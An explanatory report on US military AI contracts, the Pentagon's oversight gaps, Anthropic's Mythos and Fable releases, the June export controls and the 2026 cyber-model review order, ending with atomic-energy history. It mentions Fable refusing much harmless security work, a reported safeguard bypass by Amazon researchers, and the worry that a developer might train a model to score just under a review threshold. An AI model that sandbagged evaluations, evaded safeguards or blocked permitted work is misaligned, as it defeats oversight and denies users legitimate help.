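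The main existing rule is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets on their own. It permits these weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot, but designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent. Because the directive refers to "judgment", a government lawyer could argue that it does not require "human control".

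In response to the concern that the government could rewrite its rules, OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published clauses only partly support this. The sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, which suggests a fixed version, but "law, regulation, or Department policy" and "applicable law" carry no date. Another clause may settle the question, but on the published text the department has a fair argument that a new policy changes what the contract allows.

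OpenAI's third red line has the same form as the first part of the weapons clause. It bars the model from taking over high-stakes decisions that already need a human's approval.

The surveillance language is better. The February version forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with a list of existing statutes and orders, so it added little. The March addition forbids deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. American law does not generally stop agencies from buying such data, so the contract adds a real restriction. But it covers only deliberate monitoring, which leaves out the accidental collection that Amodei had warned about. The department also told OpenAI that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, and excluding whole agencies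 is easier to check than restricting what users may do.

OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards than on contract clauses. It supplies the model only through the cloud, runs its own "safety stack" (the filters and trained refusals around the model), and keeps engineers with security clearances involved. It expects to verify compliance itself using classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests. Anthropic had no comparable way to see how the department used Claude after delivery.

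This is odd, because Hegseth objected to Anthropic having a veto, and his department then bought a service that OpenAI can filter while people are using it. The department may have cared more about getting "all lawful purposes" into the contract than about who ran the filters. But the published clauses don't settle who prevails if OpenAI's filters block a lawful request. They give OpenAI "full discretion" over its filters and give the department permission for every lawful purpose, so each side could cite the contract in its favor. OpenAI would also have to worry about the D.C. Circuit's ruling that training a model to refuse can count as manipulating it.

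Google's contract reportedly states that the system is not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and "should not be used" for either "without appropriate human oversight and control". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* quotes the full sentence. Contracts normally impose duties with "shall", while "should" usually expresses a hope. The oversight qualification also seems to apply to both uses, so mass surveillance of Americans might be acceptable if a person supervised it properly. Google's sentence is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it expressly includes "target selection" among the things that need human control.

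Other reported terms greatly weaken that sentence. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Google told Axios it remained committed to the "consensus" against both uses without appropriate human oversight.

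| Supplier and subject | Wording or arrangement | Kind of limit | Who checks | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: autonomous weapons | Forbidden where existing rules require human control | Restates existing law and policy | OpenAI, through classifiers and cleared staff | OpenAI may end the contract |
| OpenAI: high-stakes decisions | Forbidden where existing rules require a human's approval | Restates existing law and policy | The same | The same |
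| OpenAI: domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Contractual ban that goes beyond existing law | The same | The same |
| OpenAI: deployment | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own filters | Technical safeguard | OpenAI | OpenAI can update the filters |
| Google: weapons and surveillance | "Should not be used for" either without appropriate human oversight | Statement of intent, of doubtful legal force | Nobody, in the reported terms | No veto over lawful operations, and no reported remedy |
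| Google: filters | Google helps adjust them at the government's request | Technical safeguard that the government can have loosened | The government | No reported remedy |
| SpaceX (xAI) | "Lawful operational use" | Existing law only | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |

Oracle's own announcement is as brief as the entry for SpaceX. Oracle (2026) describes its agreement as being "for lawful use".

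Ending the contract is the only remedy OpenAI mentions, and it says it does not expect a violation. If it ended the contract, OpenAI would lose a large customer that had just shown, with Anthropic, how it treats a supplier that breaks off negotiations.

### One request put to each supplier

Suppose a military command wants a model to scan video from surveillance drones, pick out rocket launchers along a front, rank them and send their coordinates to armed drones, which attack them. A colonel approves the type of target, a forty-kilometre stretch of the front and a six-hour period, but nobody approves the individual strikes. The command's lawyers consider the operation lawful.

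Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would have covered this.

OpenAI's contract probably permits it. The weapons clause refers to the department's policy, under which the colonel's decision could well count as an appropriate level of human judgment. OpenAI says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract excludes. But in this example the model stays on a server and the drones only need a radio link. An enemy can jam that link, which gives the military a good reason to dislike the arrangement but doesn't make it impossible. OpenAI's filters might still block the request, and the two sides would then have a dispute that the contract doesn't settle.

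In July OpenAI clarified its position on such cases. Its principles for national-security work rule out systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation and limits set by humans. But OpenAI explains that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must decide matters such as the type of target, the duration and the area, which are the three things the colonel decided. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of it need "heightened scrutiny". OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls the company's February restrictions consistent with these principles. That is true if "direct autonomous weapons" always meant directing them without a person making such decisions. Most people who read the February red line probably thought it ruled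 out more than that. In late November Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described it simply as a ban.

Google's wording covers the request, because ranking launchers is target selection, but the word "appropriate" still allows the colonel to make it. If Gemini, Google's model, refused to help, Google would have to help change the filters. Under SpaceX's announced term, the only question is whether the request is lawful, which was already settled in the example.

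OpenAI's clause does add some protection against breaches of department policy. If the command in the example left out the colonel, it would be breaking the directive. A directive is department policy, so breaking it does not necessarily make an attack unlawful, and a supplier whose contract requires only lawful use might have no grounds for complaint. OpenAI could claim a breach because its clause mentions policy as well as law. This protection is useful, at least until the department changes the policy.

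### The Pentagon's checks on itself

In all of these contracts, much depends on what the department considers appropriate and whether it follows its own guidance. It adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and a May 2021 memorandum turned them into six "tenets" of responsible AI. The tenets stress oversight across the department, verification and real-time monitoring, but they aren't binding. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

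A 2022 plan listed 64 tasks needed to put the tenets into practice. GAO reported on 14 October that 29 of them were unfinished as of April 2026. The department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. The council where the services are supposed to resolve problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had difficulties during that time that more collaboration could have eased, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

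GAO also surveyed ten officials from different parts of the department, each about one AI project, such as automatic target recognition. Six had identified risks in using their project in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor theirs continuously after deployment. Four answered that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) words this answer more closely, saying that no requirements matched the tenets.

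The four cases, which news reports emphasized, are limited evidence about the department as a whole. The department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and GAO did not choose its ten at random. Even if it had, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about one in eight to three in four. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when few requirements may have been written, and most had taken at least first steps towards the tenets. The survey does show that a military AI project can get under way without the tenets appearing in its requirements, and that the official responsible for it may not know who will monitor it afterwards. The empty posts and the lapsed council are stronger evidence, because they concern the whole department and don't depend on ten people's answers.

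They also bear on Directive 3000.09, because an officer can exercise appropriate judgment over a weapon only if someone has found out where it fails and told them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made roughly this point to Military Times, adding that the department needs staff to teach its forces about AI.

The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a written charter and to deal with the staffing. By 22 October it had done neither, and it did not answer NPR's question about when it would, according to KJZZ. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. In a speech at SpaceX in January, Hegseth had said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

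According to GAO, the January strategy in which Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" clauses also redefined responsible AI, which now calls for models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. GAO also says that the office in charge of responsible AI has reported since August 2025 to Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wants suppliers to trust the department's safeguards, but the office he supervises is seven people short.

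### What the staff could change

Google employees protested again in April 2026, when more than 560 of them published a letter against classified military work hours before news of the company's Pentagon deal came out, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The letter asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject the deal, and it soon had more than 600 signatures, many from staff at DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google kept the contract. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, defended it the same day.

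In 2018, when Google was smaller, there had been more than six times as many signatures. Opinion at the company may have shifted since then, or people who objected may have left or expected to lose. The timing was also much worse for the protesters. In 2018 Google could quietly let a contract lapse when it came up for renewal, but in 2026 the agreement was nearly final when the letter appeared, and Google's managers had just watched the government try to cut a rival off from its customers.

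Staff have the most leverage when the company can't easily replace them and the customer can't easily replace the company. DeepMind's researchers may still be hard to replace, since they have plenty of other offers, but the Pentagon has eight suppliers and could easily do without one that gave in to its employees. The Maven programme, for example, continued after Google left, and by 2026 a Maven toolkit built by the software company Palantir was running Claude.

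Internal objections seem to have worked on a narrower question. In February Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. A company can drop one weapons project without damaging its relationship with the whole department. It is hard to tell how much staff influenced the decision, since managers may also have had commercial reasons.

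Some OpenAI employees had backed Anthropic in court, and management responded by consulting staff before it published the July principles. It held "listening sessions" across the company, brought in employees from research, safety and policy, and hired David Kris, a national-security expert, to run the process. The employees got a written framework and a procedure for applying it to new contracts, but no ban on targeting and no power to stop a contract that the framework allows.

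OpenAI expects its decisions under the principles to form a kind of "case law", which it will share with the company as far as secrecy allows. Researchers may therefore learn more than the public about what "appropriate human judgment" means in practice. But OpenAI also accepts in the same document that its own visibility "may appropriately be limited" in very sensitive settings, which is hard to reconcile with its February promise to verify the red lines independently. On the most secret work, a few engineers with clearances may be the only people at OpenAI who would know if something had gone wrong, and the law forbids them to tell their colleagues what they have seen.

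## Mythos, Fable and the government's part in choosing who gets a model first

The Pentagon's disputes with its suppliers concerned models that were already on sale. But when Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, it said it had no plans to release it generally. Within ten weeks the US government had given itself a part in deciding who gets such models first, and had then used a different power to force two of them offline.

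Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but it is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system people choose for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers of both programs have patched these flaws, which is good evidence that they were real. The figure of "thousands" rested mostly on Anthropic's word at the time, because the company withheld details of unpatched flaws.

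Anthropic withheld Mythos because attackers could use the same skill, and repairs take time. In June it estimated that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so withholding Mythos could only give defenders a head start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the independent developer Simon Willison called withholding it "a reasonable trade-off", although he did not get access himself.

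### Who got in

Anthropic admitted users through Project Glasswing. The programme's launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was offering access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and for most of them Anthropic thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic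 Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations.

Anthropic chose organisations for the software they look after, and it named no university among its partners. An academic who maintains open-source software could apply through a programme for maintainers, and Anthropic promised priority in later rounds to "safety testers", who might include some university groups. But neither announcement offered a route to access for professors who only wanted to study how the model finds flaws.

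Foreign organisations had better access, at least from June. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also helped test the safeguards on Mythos's public successor before its release. In April, Anthropic said it was discussing Mythos's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials, but it did not list the NSA or any other part of the government as a partner.

Two hundred organisations is very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic itself estimated would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic's best defence is that finding flaws was no longer the slow part. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and people still had to verify each one, tell the maintainer and write a repair. Giving more organisations access would mainly have lengthened the queue of flaws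 awaiting that work. This argument is weaker for organisations that would have scanned and repaired their own code. It also offers little to a small security company that competes with CrowdStrike and had no published procedure for asking why CrowdStrike got the model and it didn't.

### The order of 2 June, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on the day of the Glasswing expansion. The order gave several departments 60 days to set up a procedure for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Suppose the company in the earlier example has nearly finished Plover, its model for finding faults in waterworks software, and decides to take part.

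1. The company volunteers Plover, while still developing it, and asks whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure Plover's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. They share the assessment with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
3. The director of the NSA decides whether Plover passes the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian systems.
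4. If Plover passes, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The arrangement is subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
5. The company and officials together select the trusted partners that will have early access.

An earlier draft of the order called for up to 90 days, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE (2026) cites, and Trump had put off signing it in May. In the final order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer.

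The order says it is not meant "to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company can release a model without the government's permission, and it breaks no law if it ignores all five steps. The NSA's director can't stop a release even if the benchmark results alarm him.

The fifth step is the vaguest. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or specify how long "early" access lasts or when everyone else may have the model. It also doesn't specify what happens to the government's own access after 30 days. Another part of the order suggests who the intended partners are, since it directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The university laboratory that wants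 Plover might also qualify, but the order doesn't specify whom the professor should ask. If officials turn her down, she can't rely on the order in court, because it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States".

### The export controls of June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards redirected cybersecurity and sensitive biology requests to an older model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient.

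On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 a week later. The release is just about consistent with that statement, because the difficulty was in making safeguards both strong and precise. Anthropic made Fable's safeguards strong by giving up precision, so Fable also refused a lot of harmless security work.

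At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model. The ban applied even to Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past some of Fable's safeguards. Accounts differ on what the researchers obtained from the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the government's side, mostly from unnamed officials. By the government's account, Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos, and Anthropic dismissed the government's concerns. Officials had also told Anthropic that this release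 would be the first test case for the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic called the bypass minor in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and gave the details on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable models.

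Anthropic was testing its own product and had a lot of money at stake. But most of these models were public, so the government could easily have shown any error in the comparison, and the officials who spoke to Fox Business offered no technical evidence against it. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic seems to have been right about the danger of this particular bypass. Anonymous accounts are not enough to establish whether it was slow or dismissive on the telephone. The officials also had less time than Anthropic's later analysis suggests, since they had just heard of a possible flaw in a product that, according to the company, had gone out to hundreds of millions of people.

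The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were American organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed their access to Mythos 5.

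Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupts more innocent programmers. The company promised government evaluators earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work beside them, and computing power for their research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He dropped the export licence requirement in exchange for security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

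Ten days after the President signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, his Commerce Department imposed one on a single company. The department lifted the requirement once the company promised to do much of what the order had called voluntary.

### A rule about passports

American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's own country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The rule is manageable for a factory that makes a few sensitive parts. It is harder for AI companies to follow because they recruit from all over the world and nearly all their employees use the model.

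Suppose a Canadian engineer wrote part of Fable's safeguards. From Friday evening she may not send the model a prompt, so she can't test any repair she makes to them. An American colleague can run the test for her, but a careful lawyer would tell him not to show her the output until it was clear whether that counts as access. If the order lasted, the company would have to sort accounts, logs and perhaps meetings by citizenship. The foreign staff barred from the model would include some of the people best able to fix the fault that caused the order.

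The company's customers would have similar trouble. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A bank in Ohio may never have asked its programmers their nationalities. A university laboratory would probably have more trouble, because it depends on foreign doctoral students and has fewer lawyers.

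Nationality is also a poor guide to who might misuse a tool for hacking. Under the directive, an American criminal could keep using Fable while the British officials who had tested its safeguards could not. Commerce probably chose the rule because export law, the quickest power available, is mostly about foreigners. If officials had first asked Anthropic to take Fable down altogether, they may have wanted a complete shutdown, which the nationality rule achieved.

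Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. It objected that this order met none of those conditions, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop all new releases, since nobody can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses.

### The framework in use

OpenAI let the government help choose its users before the framework existed. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had approved. But the company objected to making such vetting "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE.

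Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework by the order's deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials showed it to a larger group of companies at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies there agreed to it.

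The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House decided not to publish it. The Next Web quotes an official telling reporters that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished more than two months later. He also asks whether it prevents American developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters a good deal to Britain's institute.

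This secrecy works against the framework's purpose, because the framework relies on companies choosing to join. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefings won't opt in because they don't know enough about it. The large developers that commented on the draft know enough to decide.

Outsiders know about the framework's scope only from leaks. According to people who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Open models are exempt, which is odd on safety grounds. Their developers can't switch them off the way Anthropic switched off Fable, so a preview would be most useful for them. The administration may have thought that open models were not yet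 capable enough to matter, or that their foreign developers would never volunteer, but it has not published its reasons.

How companies gain admission to the trusted-partner programme is as unclear as the programme's scope. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America and reports confusion about it outside the administration.

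The most important release since then was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own safety framework. Axios reported that day that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The version OpenAI began releasing on 3 September refuses advanced cyber requests. This looks much like Anthropic's division between Mythos and Fable. OpenAI said it was applying its own rules, but as long as the government's framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how much of such a decision is the company's.

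Anthropic still restricts its strongest cyber model. It released Fable 5.1 to everyone on 1 September but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 6 October it replaced the invitation list with three access tiers that security professionals can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

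### The Accord and the Force

AI agents broke into other organisations' systems over the summer, which led to the government's next two measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the President's preferred name for AI). The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

The Accord mainly concerns whether companies control their own models and has little to do with who may use them. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent committee of its board will aim to have reviewed its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met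 with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The Accord has nonetheless helped some independent researchers get access. In November OpenAI named four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said that this work supported its commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the evaluators can see source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. That is much deeper access than Glasswing offered anyone. But OpenAI chose the four, and they study whether its models and safeguards behave as intended.

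Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, one of its three vice chairs is Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and Hegseth is a member. The task force has 120 days to send the President recommendations on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

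Scientists take part as advisers. At its first meeting the Force asked the President's council of science advisers to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". Clayton has also said that the Force is considering whether to make developers report incidents. For now the Force can only make recommendations, and some Democrats in Congress have objected that a task force is no substitute for enforceable safeguards.

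### An intelligence agency as examiner

The NSA is a natural choice to judge a model's hacking skill. Few people can tell a routine bug from one that would let an enemy into a power grid, and the agency employs many of them. It also knows something about what foreign intelligence services can already do, which helps it judge whether a new model would add much to their abilities.

Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose here. A serious test may use unpatched flaws, and publishing the test would reveal them. A developer that knew the threshold might also train its model to score just below it, to avoid the delay and the month of government scrutiny that covered models face.

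In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, Iris Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards while cleared officials keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and the right staff. They take money from the Department of Defense but not from the developers, so they would be less independent of the Pentagon than of Anthropic.

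A further difficulty is that the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national-security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA is therefore likely to use the models it examines, and has some reason to prefer that others get them late. The order limits this risk by capping the government's head start at 30 days and setting up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find flaws and distribute repairs. Neither provision settles what the NSA should do with a flaw that it finds in those 30 days and would rather keep secret.

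The criticism that there are no public criteria is harder to answer, because the need to hide exploits doesn't justify keeping the rest of the framework secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. Liu wants the government's standards institute, NIST, to publish what an organization must do to qualify as a trusted partner. An enemy would probably learn little from a rule that a water company needs a security team and a record of installing patches.

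The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The administration can reply that the order forbids that reading and that nobody has to sign up. Companies have reason to doubt this after June, when Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw its models and, two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that declines the review now has to consider what else the government might do. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

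RANE fears that such controls will slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals. That fear seems exaggerated if the delay is 30 days, since Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos-class capabilities from the public for two months. It is more reasonable if companies can't predict how long the delay will be, as was the case in June.

A licensing law would at least have written criteria, a deadline and probably an appeal, while the voluntary scheme has only a deadline for the government's preview. A company that dislikes its treatment may find it hard to sue, because on paper it agreed to everything.

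Defenders of the government can fairly answer that Anthropic's own choices in April were no more open. The company gave access to whomever it liked, kept most of the names private and offered no appeal. Nobody had elected it, whereas officials answer to the President and Congress. But an applicant Anthropic rejected could try another developer once one had a comparable model. If officials help choose the partners for every covered model, they may reject the same applicant each time, and the present rules don't require them to explain why.

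## Atomic energy in the United States, 1945–1954

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress transferred control of atomic energy from the army, which had built the bomb, to a new civilian commission. Some people now want to copy that commission for AI. Many of the scientists who lobbied for the Act had come out of the war believing that nobody in power had listened to them. This was true of most of them, although officials had listened to the most senior.

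### Advice on using the bomb

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee, a secret group to advise on atomic policy until Congress created a permanent body. Three of its eight members were scientists who managed wartime research: Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton. Four physicists from the bomb project advised the committee, including Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory. On 1 June the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

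Many scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago disagreed. In June a committee there, led by the physicist James Franck, argued that the United States would lose the trust it needed to prevent an arms race if it launched a surprise attack. The Franck Report proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. The four physicists answered on 16 June that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", and the Interim Committee kept to its recommendation.

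Leo Szilard, who had helped write the Franck Report, then circulated a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. It gathered 70 signatures but none at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer advised the physicist Edward Teller that the laboratory's scientists should stay out of the matter. The petition went up through the army, and Truman did not see it before Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, meanwhile looked for evidence that Szilard had breached security and found none.

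The petition doesn't show that most scientists opposed using the bomb. When the Chicago laboratory's director surveyed 150 of them that July, only about one in eight ruled out using it in combat. Fifteen percent wanted the military to use it in whatever way would bring surrender with the fewest Allied deaths. Forty-six percent chose a military demonstration in Japan, followed by full use if Japan still held out, and 26 percent preferred a demonstration in America before Japanese observers. The term "military demonstration" is vague enough to include an attack on a naval base.

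### Two bills

The Interim Committee also prepared a law for peacetime. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted a bill for a nine-member commission that would include four military officers. The minutes of the Interim Committee (1945) for 19 July show that Bush and Conant wanted only civilians on the commission. Royall, who was also a brigadier general, replied that the field was mainly military and that Congress would act sooner if the membership reflected this. Conant worried about the commission's power over university laboratories, and Bush thought the censorship provisions were too broad.

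Bush and Conant, two of the most senior scientists in government, had raised the main objections to the bill before anyone outside government had read it. In October, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a revised version, and both scientists testified for it. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, they and Groves told the House that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse. Bush and Conant may have accepted a flawed law to avoid a long delay.

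The scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, the project's uranium site in Tennessee, were much less willing to accept it. A history from Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, reports that many there thought the free exchange of scientific information should resume now that the war was over. Scientists at both sites formed associations, which joined that autumn in what became the Federation of American Scientists. They gave interviews, explained nuclear physics to senators and demanded to testify. The House committee had planned one day of hearings but added a second after they protested. Time magazine described a "parade of scientists" objecting to the bill's security provisions before congressional committees.

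Truman withdrew his support for the May–Johnson bill, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, S. 1717. McMahon presented the choice as one between military and civilian control. This was slightly unfair, since civilians could also have held a majority on the commission proposed in the May–Johnson bill. But the commissioners would have worked part-time, while a full-time administrator and deputy ran the organisation. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that critics thought the military could gain influence through these two posts, because officers could fill them. The July minutes support the critics, since they record Groves asking that the administrator not need the commission's approval for individual decisions.

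McMahon's bill changed a good deal before it became law.

| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's bill, December 1945 | Act of August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sit on the commission | Nine part-time members, with officers eligible | Five full-time civilians | Five full-time members who may hold no other job |
| The military's role | Officers could serve as administrator and deputy | No seat on the commission, and civilians keep the weapons | An officer heads one division, and a liaison committee has a route of appeal to the President |
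| Secrecy penalties | Up to 10 years in prison | Those of existing espionage law | Up to 20 years, or life or death for intent to injure the United States |
| Freedom of research | Sweeping powers for the commission over research | Basic scientific findings free to publish | No licence for research, but the commission controls material and weapons data stay secret |

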